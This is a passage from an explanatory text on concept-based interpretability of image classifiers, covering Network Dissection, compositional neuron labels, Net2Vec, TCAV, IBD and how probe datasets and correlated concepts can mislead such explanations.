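Some units also respond to more than one kind of thing. Bau and colleagues show one unit in GoogLeNet that is active on horses and dogs, and another that is active on white ellipsoids and jets. A single label describes only part of what such a unit responds to. The label "horse" would be partly right for the first unit, but we could not conclude from the unit's activity that a picture contains a horse, because the picture might show a dog.

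Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained to recognise ImageNet's objects and continued its training on scenes. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their label. One unit that had matched white dogs came to match "white", then "crystalline" and finally "waterfall". Of the 117 units that changed, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to a similar texture, 18 to a similar colour and only 13 to a similar kind of object. Perhaps the white-dog unit had always responded to a pale, shaggy pattern, and "dog" was the best label for it while the training images included dogs. The experiment can't confirm this, since training also changed the unit's weights.

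### Labels with AND, OR and NOT

A single concept may describe a unit too crudely, so *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the masks and the IoU but allows labels that combine concepts from the list. The labelled region for "water OR river" contains every pixel with either label. The region for "bed AND bedroom" contains the bed pixels in bedroom photographs, and the region for "water AND NOT blue" contains the water pixels that aren't blue.

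With Broden's concepts and three ways to connect them, there are about 15 billion possible formulas of three terms. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which builds formulas one term at a time. It keeps the ten best single concepts, extends each with every concept on the list, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this up to a chosen length.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" tested logical combinations of concepts on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using the 1,105 concepts that occur in the ADE part of Broden. Single labels, which are equivalent to ordinary Network Dissection, had an average IoU of 0.059. Formulas of up to ten terms raised the average by 68%, to 0.099. Formulas with more than ten terms added little.

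One unit had the label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The three-term formula scored 0.12 and the ten-term formula 0.17. The longest formula includes bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and similar places, and excludes football fields and railings. The unit responds to sports grounds, but Broden has no single word for them, so "bullring" was the closest match.

Longer formulas also distinguish units that ordinary dissection gives the same label. "Bed" was the best single label for ten units. With three-term formulas, four units shared the label "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)", and 97% of the labels in the layer were unique to one unit.

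The gain in IoU is weaker evidence than it looks. The search picks the highest-scoring formula, and a limit of ten terms still allows every shorter formula, so raising the limit can hardly lower the score. Some of the gain may also come from the larger area that combined concepts cover. A rare concept covers too few pixels to score well against a mask covering 0.5% of them, and joining several with OR adds area even if the concepts are unrelated. At the average IoU of 0.099, mask and label still don't overlap on more than 90% of their combined area.

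Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned some meaningful combination and that the other 40 responded to at least some unrelated things, which makes them polysemantic. The 88 fell into three groups:

| What the formula describes | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A general idea, in related words | 50 | towers, bathrooms |
| A general idea, in words that seem unrelated | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
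| A narrower version of a listed concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |

The cradle, bus and fire escape all have vertical rails, which Broden does not label. The formula lists only these examples, so a person has to look at the pictures to see what they share. Without the pictures, the unit would seem to respond to three unrelated things. So for roughly a third of the meaningful units, a reader cannot tell from the logical formula alone what the unit responds to.

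Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to predict how edits to an image would change its classification, which is a more demanding test than the IoU. The unit for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole". When they coloured the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the prediction changed to "grotto". Several other networks made the same mistake, so it probably comes from the training photographs. Another unit, important to "clean room", had a formula that included igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room", though only in the network they had dissected. These are hand-picked successes, and editing a picture affects many units at once, but they show that a label can lead to a correct and surprising prediction.

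Beam search does not always find the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU. It calculates an upper limit on the IoU each partial formula could still reach and discards those that cannot beat the best one so far. On Broden, the formula from beam search differed from the optimal one for 9% of the units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161.

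For the ResNet-18 units where the two searches disagreed, the average IoU was nearly the same, 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal search. More importantly, formulas with nearly the same score can have quite different meanings. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. Broden has no pictures of a ball pit in a dining room, so nothing supports that part of the formula. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has exactly the same IoU but doesn't imply this.

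On Broden, the search that guarantees an optimal result takes about an hour and a half per unit, roughly as long as plain beam search. Faster versions of beam search take about two minutes. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running a fast search first, then the optimal search only on units that turn out to match something.

Combining labels doesn't solve the problem of concepts missing from Broden. Mu and Andreas also warn against treating a formula as causal proof that the network encodes a concept, or the lack of one as proof that it doesn't. Each formula still describes only one unit. If the scene classifier represented "bed" through the joint activity of a dozen units, none of which followed beds closely on its own, neither method would report a bed detector.

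## Directions learned from labelled examples: Net2Vec, TCAV and IBD

A layer of 256 units has too few units to give each of Broden's 1,197 concepts its own. If the layer represents most of them, concepts must share units, and "bed" may correspond to a weighted combination of several units' activations. The weights define a direction in feature space, with one coordinate per unit. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) starts from this counting argument and measures how often such a combination matches a labelled concept better than the best single unit does.

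### How many units a concept takes

Fong and Vedaldi ran Broden's images through an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and used nearly the same masks as Network Dissection. For each concept, they learned one weight per unit. A pixel counts as part of the concept if the weights of the units that respond there add up to more than zero. Giving one unit a positive weight and the others zero is equivalent to the single-unit method, which makes the two easy to compare. To recognise whether a concept appears anywhere in an image, they weighted each unit's average activation instead. They learned the weights on one part of Broden and compared the results on another.

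In the fifth layer, the learned weights did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts when segmenting images, and for 88.1% when classifying them. In the first layer, the figures were 91.6% and 87.8%. A single unit did better mostly on concepts with few training images, where the weights overfitted, or on objects that covered less than 1% of the image on average.

For most categories, recognition stopped improving at about 50 of the 256 units, and for scenes at about 15. For marking a concept's pixels, 8 units were enough for materials and parts and 16 for objects, but colours needed 128. The colour result is probably due more to the masks than to the network. An average colour covers about 9% of all pixels and each unit's mask only 0.5%, so it would take at least 18 units to cover the colour even if their masks never overlapped. The recognition task has no such limit,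 so it is better evidence that concepts are spread over several units.

Units also take part in several concepts. One unit in the fifth layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of the units were each the best match for at least 20 concepts in the pixel task. With 682 concepts and 64 units, the average was about 11 concepts per unit, so some sharing was unavoidable, but it was uneven. In the later layers, many units were not the best match for any concept.

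Network Dissection's labels are still of some use. For 82% of the concepts in the fifth layer, units with a higher IoU also tended to get larger weights, so a unit labelled "dog" is usually an important part of the mixture for "dog".

Concepts treated as directions can also be compared by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With the weights from the recognition task, the directions closest to "bedroom" were "headboard" (0.90), "bed" (0.85) and "pillow" (0.84). The photographs with these three labels are largely of bedrooms, so the weights learned from them would be similar whether or not the network represents bedrooms by their furniture.

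### TCAV: does the class score rise along the direction?

Fong and Vedaldi show that a layer contains a direction for "bed", but not whether the bedroom score depends on it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") to test for this dependence. They designed it so that users can bring their own concepts, using only a set of example pictures without outlines. In one test, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.

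To test whether "bedroom" depends on "bed", the user collects photographs of beds and a set of random photographs. The network processes both sets up to a chosen layer, and each photograph becomes one long list of activations. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the list has 512 × 196 = 100,352 entries. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. It looks for a vector v and a constant b such that, for a photograph with activations a,

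v · a + b > 0 if the photograph shows a bed, and v · a + b < 0 if it is a random one.

The points where the sum equals zero form a flat boundary through feature space. The vector v is normal (at right angles) to this boundary and points to the side with the beds. Scaled to length 1, v is the concept activation vector, or CAV. A classifier like this one, trained on a network's activations, is called a probe.

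The next step uses the part of the network above the chosen layer. Let h(a) be the bedroom score that this part computes from the activations a. The sensitivity of the score to "bed" is the directional derivative

S = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(a) gives the rate at which the score changes with each activation. If S is positive, a small step in the bed direction raises the bedroom score for this photograph. The TCAV score for "bed" and "bedroom" is the share of bedroom photographs for which S is positive. If S is positive for 150 of 200 photographs, the score is 0.75.

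The TCAV score uses only the sign of S, so a steep rise and a barely measurable one count the same. *Best of both worlds* (2021) adds that even a large S shows only that the gradient lines up with the direction, not how much the direction contributed to the decision. For example, if beds have already raised the class score close to its maximum, one more step in the bed direction may hardly change it.

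In the last layer of the simplified networks described at the start, the class score is a weighted sum of the unit averages. The gradient is therefore the same for every photograph, so S always has the same sign and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Intermediate values appear only in layers whose activations still pass through non-linear steps, such as the ReLU, before the class score is computed.

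A linear classifier will produce a direction even when both sets of training pictures are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the probe repeatedly, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5, the score they expect from a meaningless direction. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for the class "zebra" but failed the test, while "striped" passed. With 500 runs, a small but steady difference from 0.5 would also pass, so significance is little evidence of a large effect. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses a more careful baseline, the average TCAV score in each layer of directions trained on random images.

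The caption experiment mentioned earlier, in which heatmaps did no better than chance, was designed to test TCAV. Kim and colleagues trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in captioned pictures. For one network the caption always matched the object, and for the others it was wrong in varying proportions of the pictures. To find out what each network relied on, they removed the captions and measured the accuracy again. If accuracy stayed high, the network had been using the object.

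For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object, and TCAV gave "image" a higher score than "caption" in each of them. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the share of wrong captions, and so did the TCAV score for "image". The scores therefore agreed with an independent check, but the experimenters could isolate each concept. For example, they learned the "caption" direction from pictures in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption. This kind of control isn't possible for beds when the examples are a few hundred photographs from Broden.

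A direction learned for one concept can also capture things that appear with it in the training pictures. Kim and colleagues learned a direction for "CEO" from ImageNet pictures and sorted striped images by their similarity to it. The three most similar images showed pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the training pictures.

### IBD: a class as a sum of concepts

TCAV tests one concept at a time, so the scores for "bed", "lamp" and "pillow" cannot be added up to a whole. In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition* (IBD), Zhou and colleagues instead look for a set of concepts that together make up a class. In the last layer, the weights for "bedroom" form a vector w with one entry per unit. IBD writes it as

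w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

Each q is the direction of a labelled concept, each s is the amount of that concept in the class, and r is the residual, the part of w that the chosen concepts do not reproduce.

Zhou and colleagues learned directions for 660 objects and parts from Broden. Unlike in TCAV, they trained each classifier on single positions in the activation map, with Broden's outlines as labels, and repeatedly added negative examples it had got wrong. The floor next to a bed therefore counts as "not bed", and the direction should include less of the surroundings than if one label covered the whole picture.

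The method then builds the sum one concept at a time. It tries every concept on the list, keeps the one that leaves the shortest residual, and repeats this with the remaining concepts. The amounts s must all be positive, because Zhou and colleagues consider "less stove" harder to understand than "more bed". In the toy classifier at the beginning, the stove unit had a weight of −1.2 for "bedroom", which IBD could not report as evidence against a bedroom. *ELUDE* (2022), a related method, allows negative weights, so that labelled concepts can account for more of the classifier.

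Multiplying both sides by the activations of one photograph splits its score into contributions:

score = s₁(q₁ · a) + s₂(q₂ · a) + … + sₙ(qₙ · a) + r · a + constant

For a photograph classified as a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 21.0%, "palm" 7.6%, "tail" 6.6% and "brush" 5.7%, with smaller shares for "sculpture", "sheep" and "flower". "Tail" and "sheep" make sense because gardeners clip hedges into animal shapes. The residual made up the other 46.0%, and in many explanations it is larger.

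The two earlier kinds of explanation are special cases of this sum. A class activation map doesn't split w at all, and an explanation based on Network Dissection splits it along the units' axes. When Zhou and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations for the same prediction, they found IBD's more reasonable on average than either of the earlier kinds. That is evidence that IBD's explanations are convincing, but not that they are correct.

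The sum would add up even if the directions had the wrong names, because the residual is whatever is left. In one case, VGG-16 correctly recognised a crosswalk, and IBD listed "airplane" among the main contributions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network was right for the wrong reasons. The "airplane" direction may instead partly represent something that airplane photographs and crosswalks have in common, such as tarmac.

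### Beds that come with pillows

The problem is easiest to see in a layer with only two units. Suppose the first has an activation of 1 if the photograph shows a bed and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for pillows. The true bed direction is then (1, 0). If every photograph labelled "bed" also contains pillows, they all have activations (1, 1). If the random photographs contain neither, they all have activations (0, 0).

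The boundary that leaves the most room on both sides runs halfway between the two points, and its normal is (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71). The probe separates the photographs perfectly, but its direction points as much toward "pillow" as toward "bed".

Now take a classifier whose bedroom score equals the activation of the pillow unit. It ignores beds, and its gradient is (0, 1) for every photograph. The sensitivity to "bed" is

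S = (0, 1) · (0.71, 0.71) = 0.71

This is positive for every photograph, so the TCAV score for "bed" is 1, the maximum. With the true direction, S and the score would both be 0. Training the probe 500 times does not correct this, because each run changes only the random photographs, and the pillows are in the bed photographs.

IBD can make the same mistake. If the skewed bed direction is the only one on its list, the best fit to the class weights (0, 1) is 0.71 times that direction, or (0.5, 0.5), and the residual is (−0.5, 0.5). For a photograph with a bed and pillows, the bed part contributes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the residual −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so IBD would attribute the whole score to the bed. If the list also contains a clean pillow direction, IBD chooses it first, leaving nothing for "bed". Considering concepts together therefore helps only if at least the direction for "pillow" is right.

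The error disappears if the contrast set includes pillows without beds, such as those on sofas, at (0, 1). The boundary with the most room then depends only on the first unit, and its normal is (1, 0). Some researchers use a simpler method, the pattern CAV, which subtracts the average activations of the contrast photographs from those of the concept photographs. If half of the contrast photographs show pillows without beds, this gives (1, 1) − (0, 0.5) = (1, 0.5), which still includes some of the "pillow" direction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the same effect, in which the pattern CAV mixes the directions of correlated concepts, so it recommends taking all the images for a probe from one class.

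Nicolson and colleagues found a similar effect in real networks, using artificial images of coloured shapes. The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and triangles. In one version, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common, and only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores. In another, only triangles could be red. The directions for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" also had a high score.

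The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use "red". This is likely but not certain, because a red shape is always a triangle in that version, and a network could count redness as a little extra evidence for a triangle without making any mistakes on these images.

*ICON decomposition* (2026) cites work by Erogullari and colleagues that found the same pattern in the CelebA portraits, in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The directions for the two concepts were nearly the same, and using the "necktie" direction to alter generated portraits also added moustaches.

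Kim and colleagues expected related concepts to have similar directions, and proposed relative CAVs for such cases. A relative CAV for "striped" uses dotted and meshed images as the contrast set instead of random ones. For beds, the contrast set would be pillow photographs, which works in the two-unit layer if some of the pillows are not on beds.

### Probes for 148 objects

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tried to measure how much of a typical probe's success comes from things that merely accompany the concept. They studied 148 Broden objects, each appearing in at least 150 images, in a late layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. For each object, they trained a standard probe on 50 images that contain the object and 50 that don't, then tested the probe on 200 other images, half of them with the object.

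Their main experiment tests whether a probe has learned its concept by training a second probe on the first one's mistakes. For "horse", they train a standard probe and collect 50 images without horses that it mistakes for horse images. They then train another probe with these 50 images in place of the horse images. Although this second probe is trained without any pictures labelled "horse", it should do badly on the same test images only if the standard probe had learned what a horse is.

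Across the 148 objects, the standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the deliberately bad ones 74%. Guessing gives 50%, so the bad probes had about three quarters of the standard probes' advantage over chance. The standard and bad directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

The experiment shows that 81% accuracy does not guarantee that a probe has learned the concept on its label. This is somewhat weaker than the conclusion of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, that probes can reach high accuracy while relying entirely on accompanying features. The 50 images are those that the standard probe confuses with horses, so the new direction is bound to resemble the old one to some degree. Some of the images may also share real features with horses, since the images that the "dog" probe got wrong included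 other animals.

They therefore propose three kinds of measure beyond ordinary accuracy:

- Hard accuracy is the accuracy after the background of each test image has given way to a random image without the object.
- The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for the object that comes from positions inside its outline.
- Augmentation robustness is high if the probe's output changes little when someone flips the image, removes its colours, adds noise or replaces the background.

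They also compare several ways to train a probe. A segmentation probe learns to match the object's outline, much as in Net2Vec, and a mixed probe averages the directions of the segmentation and standard probes. Each also has a version with one weight per unit for the whole image instead of one for every position. The table shows averages over five repetitions, so the standard probe's accuracy differs slightly from the 81% above.

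| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Pattern CAV | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 |
| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 |
| Standard, one weight per unit | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
| Segmentation, one weight per unit | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |
| Mixed, one weight per unit | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 |

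With new backgrounds, the standard probes' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, not far above guessing. Only about a sixth of their positive evidence came from inside the object's outline. Both numbers may overstate the problem. An object pasted onto a random background makes an unusual picture, which may disturb the network's activations in other ways. Each position in a late layer also responds to a large part of the image, so evidence just outside the outline can still come from the object.

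The robustness scores, all between 0.90 and 1, are less informative. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any direction is nearly at right angles to a given change in the activations, so a random direction unrelated to the object would also score close to 1.

Using one weight per unit improved accuracy, hard accuracy and, in most cases, the segmentation score. Having fewer weights also leaves less room for accidental patterns. A standard probe has far more weights than training images, and it separated the training images without error for all 148 objects. The standard probe for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. The probe with one weight per unit did this much less.

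The segmentation probes had the best hard accuracy, but they need outlines, recognise fewer ordinary images, and tend to pick up textures. For "car" they responded to shiny metal, while the standard probe responded to wheels and road. More training images helped both kinds of probe. They did not help the pattern CAV because a few counterexamples hardly change an average, as the two-unit example would suggest.

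Another remedy is to subtract the unwanted part from the direction. If v is the standard direction and u the one from the deliberately bad probe, both of length 1, the corrected direction is

v − (u · v)u

In the two-unit layer, the images mistaken for beds would be those with pillows only, so u is (0, 1). Subtracting 0.71 times u from (0.71, 0.71) leaves (0.71, 0), which points along the bed axis. For "car", the correction visibly reduced the road and vegetation in pictures generated to match the direction. But if u contains some of the concept itself, the subtraction removes that too. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues present the correction as an idea for future work, and training with the difficult negative images may be simpler.

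### Information that is there and information that is used

If a probe does well on new images, the layer contains information that a linear rule can use to separate the labelled images from the others. If the probe also does well on images without the object's usual surroundings, the information is probably about the object itself. Neither result shows that the network uses this information.

A linear probe's failure to find a concept is weaker evidence than its success, because the layer may encode the concept in a way that no flat boundary can separate.

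Unlike the probe's accuracy, TCAV takes the class score into account, but its result can depend on the layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues' probes recognised "striped" with more than 96% accuracy in every layer tested. TCAV scores from one late layer indicated that stripes count in favour of "tiger", while those from earlier layers showed no such sensitivity. In the network trained on coloured shapes, "cross" counted in favour of the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, although probes recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in both. Outright contradictions of this kind were rare, occurring in 5.5% of the combinations of concept and class for the coloured shapes and 2.1% for ImageNet. Because results can vary by layer, Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several.

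Imperfect directions can still be useful. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for the concept "dog" on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A step in the dog direction raised the class score in about 70% of cases for dog breeds and about 50% for most other classes, as expected if "dog" is irrelevant to them. Every method they used to train a probe gave this result, so each direction must have captured much of the concept. In several late layers, however, the dog breeds did not stand out, and more training images made little difference. They suspect that the directions there were poorly aligned even though the classes were easy to separate, and they advise against choosing a layer by the probe's accuracy alone.

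## How the choice of labelled images changes the explanation

Network Dissection, TCAV and IBD all need photographs with concept labels, and these are rarely the ones the network was trained on. People use Broden to explain scene classifiers largely because it has the labels. Researchers call a labelled collection a probe dataset when they run it through a trained network to find out what the network represents.

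The reasoning behind such an explanation goes roughly as follows. A unit or direction matches "bed" on the probe images, so it also stands for beds in the network's usual images. The bedroom score rises with it, so the network recognises bedrooms partly by their beds. This relies on three assumptions:

- The probe images resemble the network's training images.
- A word marks the same thing in every labelled set.
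- Concepts are easier to learn than the classes they explain, since a network that can't recognise beds reliably can hardly use them to recognise bedrooms.

Much of the evidence comes from Ramaswamy and colleagues, who explained one scene classifier, a ResNet18 with 365 categories, separately with two parts of Broden, ADE20K (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). They kept the network and the methods the same, so any difference between the explanations had to come from the images and their labels.

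### One classifier, two explanations

Their simplest method trains a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to reproduce the network's predictions from the human labels alone. It uses nothing from inside the network. The concepts with the largest weights serve as the explanation. The table shows four of the ten scenes they list.

| Prediction | Top concepts with ADE20K | Top concepts with Pascal |
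|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

For "bedroom", only "bed" appears in both lists, probably because the photographs differ. Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else of the room, whereas ADE20K's show whole rooms. If a lamp is outside the picture, the explanation can't give it a weight.

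Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images (about 1,200) but only 0.5% of the ADE20K images (about 100), so a regression fitted on Pascal has far more chances to link dogs to corn fields. The regression uses only the labels that accompany each prediction in the probe dataset, so it is probably more exposed to this problem than methods that use the network's activations.

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran Network Dissection with ADE20K and with Pascal, and found 123 units that passed the intersection-over-union (IoU) threshold of 0.04 on both. Their main text reports that 60 of these units got very different labels, while their appendix lists 69. Unit 239, for example, matched "pool table" on ADE20K (IoU 0.069) and "horse" on Pascal (IoU 0.171).

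The two counts may differ because it is hard to decide when two labels are very different. The list of 69 includes pairs that are not far apart in meaning, such as "car" and "bus" or "sea" and "boat". Other pairs may share a feature that neither dataset has a label for. For example, unit 384 matched "washer" on ADE20K and "bicycle" on Pascal, so it may respond to round shapes.

The units may also be polysemantic, with each set revealing only part of what they respond to. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both of their labels on the same set, and they conclude that polysemantic units don't explain the result. But a unit can't reach a high IoU for a rare concept, however well it detects that concept. Unit 239 scored 0.011 for "horse" on ADE20K. If that set contains few horses, the unit could respond strongly to all of them and still score below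 0.04.

For 32 concepts that each occur in more than 1% of the images, TCAV learned one direction from ADE20K and another from Pascal. The average AUC, the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it, was 92.0% for the ADE20K directions and 88.1% for the Pascal directions, each tested on its own dataset, where guessing gives 50%. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept was below 0.1. The text gives 0.078 and the table 0.087, which is probably right because the 32 values in the appendix also average 0.087. In a layer with 512 units, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.04, so these pairs were only slightly more alike than chance. For "sofa", the cosine was −0.009, although both directions had an AUC above 90%.

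A low cosine doesn't prove that either direction is wrong. In the two-unit layer with beds and pillows, if beds and pillows always occur together, a direction along the bed unit and one along the pillow unit separate the photographs equally well, even though the directions are at right angles. A better test would be how well a direction learned on Pascal recognises sofas in ADE20K. The cosines do show that the word "sofa" and a high AUC are not enough to determine a direction.

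### Too few images, or the wrong ones

Two probe datasets can give different explanations because of random sampling or because they contain different kinds of photographs. Adding more images reduces only the differences due to sampling. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of a TCAV direction across random choices of contrast images falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Four times as many images should therefore halve the typical deviation.

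The labels of single units are subject to the same kind of luck. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a score measured on a probe dataset can stray from its true value. For the AUC, the limit is

r = √( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

Here n is the number of images, ρ is the share of them that show the concept, and δ is the accepted risk that the error is larger than r. For "dog" with δ = 0.05, r is 0.04 on Pascal (ρ = 0.12, n = 10,103) and 0.14 on ADE20K (ρ = 0.005, n = 19,733), even though ADE20K has almost twice as many images.

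Checking many concepts at once widens the limits, because each comparison is another chance for error. If the 5% risk has to cover all 1,197 Broden concepts together, the limits for "dog" grow to 0.07 and 0.23. These are worst cases, and the real errors will usually be smaller, but it is doubtful whether a set with a hundred dogs is enough to distinguish a dog unit from a unit for some similar animal.

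Yan and colleagues also propose drawing many new samples from the probe dataset, labelling the unit again each time, and reporting a set of possible concepts instead of one. This would show readers when a label depends on a few photographs. Both ideas assume that the probe images are a random sample of the images one cares about. Resampling ADE20K, for example, cannot show how the label would change if the probe images came from Pascal.

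Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, deal with the case where this assumption fails. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps a trained network, converts its activations into concept scores, and predicts the class from those scores. The conversion often comes from Broden, although the model will classify something else. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a result from learning theory that limits the damage:

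error on the task's images ≤ error on the probe images + ½d + Ω + λ

The term d measures how well a classifier can tell the two sets of images apart. Ω accounts for the limited number of images. λ is the combined error that the best single rule for the concept would make on both sets. It is close to zero only if the concept means the same thing in both sets, which is the second assumption in the list above. Schmalwasser and colleagues assume this and focus on d.

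A practical check is to train a simple classifier to separate the probe images from the task's images, which requires no concept labels. If it separates them easily, the concept scores may be unreliable. But a large d doesn't prove that they are wrong. When the two sets are very easy to separate, the half-divergence can reach 1, which is the largest possible error for a concept that is either present or absent, so the formula allows any error, including none.

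The warning matters because the finished model may still be accurate. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that even random, meaningless concept scores can give competitive accuracy. With enough scores, the last step can reconstruct the original activations, regardless of which concepts the scores are named after.

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured the mismatch in their own study differently. They retrained the scene classifier's last layer from scratch on a probe dataset to imitate the original predictions. This layer could use all the network's features, not just labelled concepts, yet its predictions matched the original ones on only 75.7% of images with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. The figure was 89.3% for a bird classifier with the CUB photographs, which come from the same source as its training images.

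They treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the model an explanation from each set could capture. That seems too strict, since part of the shortfall may come from the small number of images. With 60% of each set used for training, ADE20K has about 32 images per scene category and Pascal about 17. Still, the two results agree, and ADE20K looks like the better match for a scene classifier.

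### The same word on different pictures

ADE20K and Pascal sometimes use different words for the same thing. Several units that matched "bus" on Pascal matched "autobus" on ADE20K, and others matched "airplane" on one and "plane" on the other. This mismatch further weakens the check for polysemantic units. Of the 69 units with very different labels, 18 had the Pascal label "bus", "train" or "airplane", and all 18 had an IoU of 0.0 for that word on ADE20K, probably because ADE20K has few or no images under these exact words. One of them had an IoU of 0.279 for "bus" on Pascal. Looking up "autobus" instead might have shown that some of the units respond to both of their concepts.

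Mismatched names are easy to fix once someone notices them, but it is harder to deal with different sets of images that share a name. For example, *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) notes that a researcher could represent a colour such as red with either plain patches or coloured objects. It suggests choosing the set for which meaningless concepts get the most consistent scores. This makes real effects easier to detect, but it doesn't show which set matches what people mean by "red".

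Chiaburu and colleagues compared three image sets for their five animals. The first was Broden's images of "striped", "dotted" and "chequered", whose mismatched sources they had criticised. An image generator made the second set from the same three words and the third from a short description of each animal, such as "white animal with black stripes".

Chiaburu and colleagues tested each set with TCAV, IBD and their own method, CoProNN, which looks for the concept images whose activations are nearest to those of the photograph. They used cosine similarity to compare each method's concept scores with the expected answer (striped for a zebra, dotted for a cheetah). The table gives the average over the five animals. The last column shows the similarity a method would get by scoring all concepts equally, which is 1/√3 for three concepts and 1/√5 for five.

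| Concept images | TCAV | IBD | CoProNN | All concepts equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broden's striped, dotted and chequered | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Generated from the same three words | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Generated from descriptions of the animals | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.45 |

With Broden's images, no method did better on average than treating all concepts alike. CoProNN scored almost 1 for the tiger and the zebra, but only because it ranked "striped" first for every animal. IBD matched "striped" to the tiger well with Broden's images (0.95) and badly with generated images (0.16), although the word and the network were the same.

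The good results in the last row mostly show that the network groups zebras with things that look like zebras, because a picture of a white animal with black stripes is very nearly a picture of a zebra. The expected answers also come from people, and the network may not use the features they expect. If it recognises cheetahs by their faces, a low score for "dotted" would be correct.

### Concepts that are harder than the class

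The remaining assumption is that networks learn concepts more easily than classes. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it by training a linear classifier for each concept on a ResNet18's features and comparing the results with how well a network recognises the classes.

They needed a measure that works for both common and rare things. Average precision ranks all images by score and asks how many of the top-ranked ones really show the concept. This favours common concepts, because even a random ranking looks good if half the images show a wall. The normalised version calculates precision as though everything were equally common:

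precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

R is the share of images with the concept that the classifier finds, F is the share of the other images that it wrongly flags, and π is the concept's assumed frequency, here 1/365 for the scenes and Broden's concepts. Suppose a bed classifier finds 80% of beds and wrongly flags 5% of the other images. Its precision is 0.80 if a fifth of the images show beds, but 0.04 if π = 1/365. Low values are therefore normal on this scale and don't mean that the classifier is nearly always wrong.

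The medians were still much lower for the concepts than for the classes. The median for Broden's concepts was 7.6%, against 37.5% for the scene classes. For CUB, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the bird species.

An explanation might contain only easy concepts, so Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the five most important concepts in IBD's explanations of each of ten scenes. In their table, 36 of the 50 concepts were harder to learn than the scene they were used to explain. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than "toilet" (39.9%), "shower" (18.8%) and the other three concepts in its explanation. For "water park", which scored 38.3%, "roller coaster" (73.0%) and "hot tub" (59.1%) were easier to learn than the scene.

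Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. That seems too strong, because a network can combine many unreliable cues into a reliable answer.

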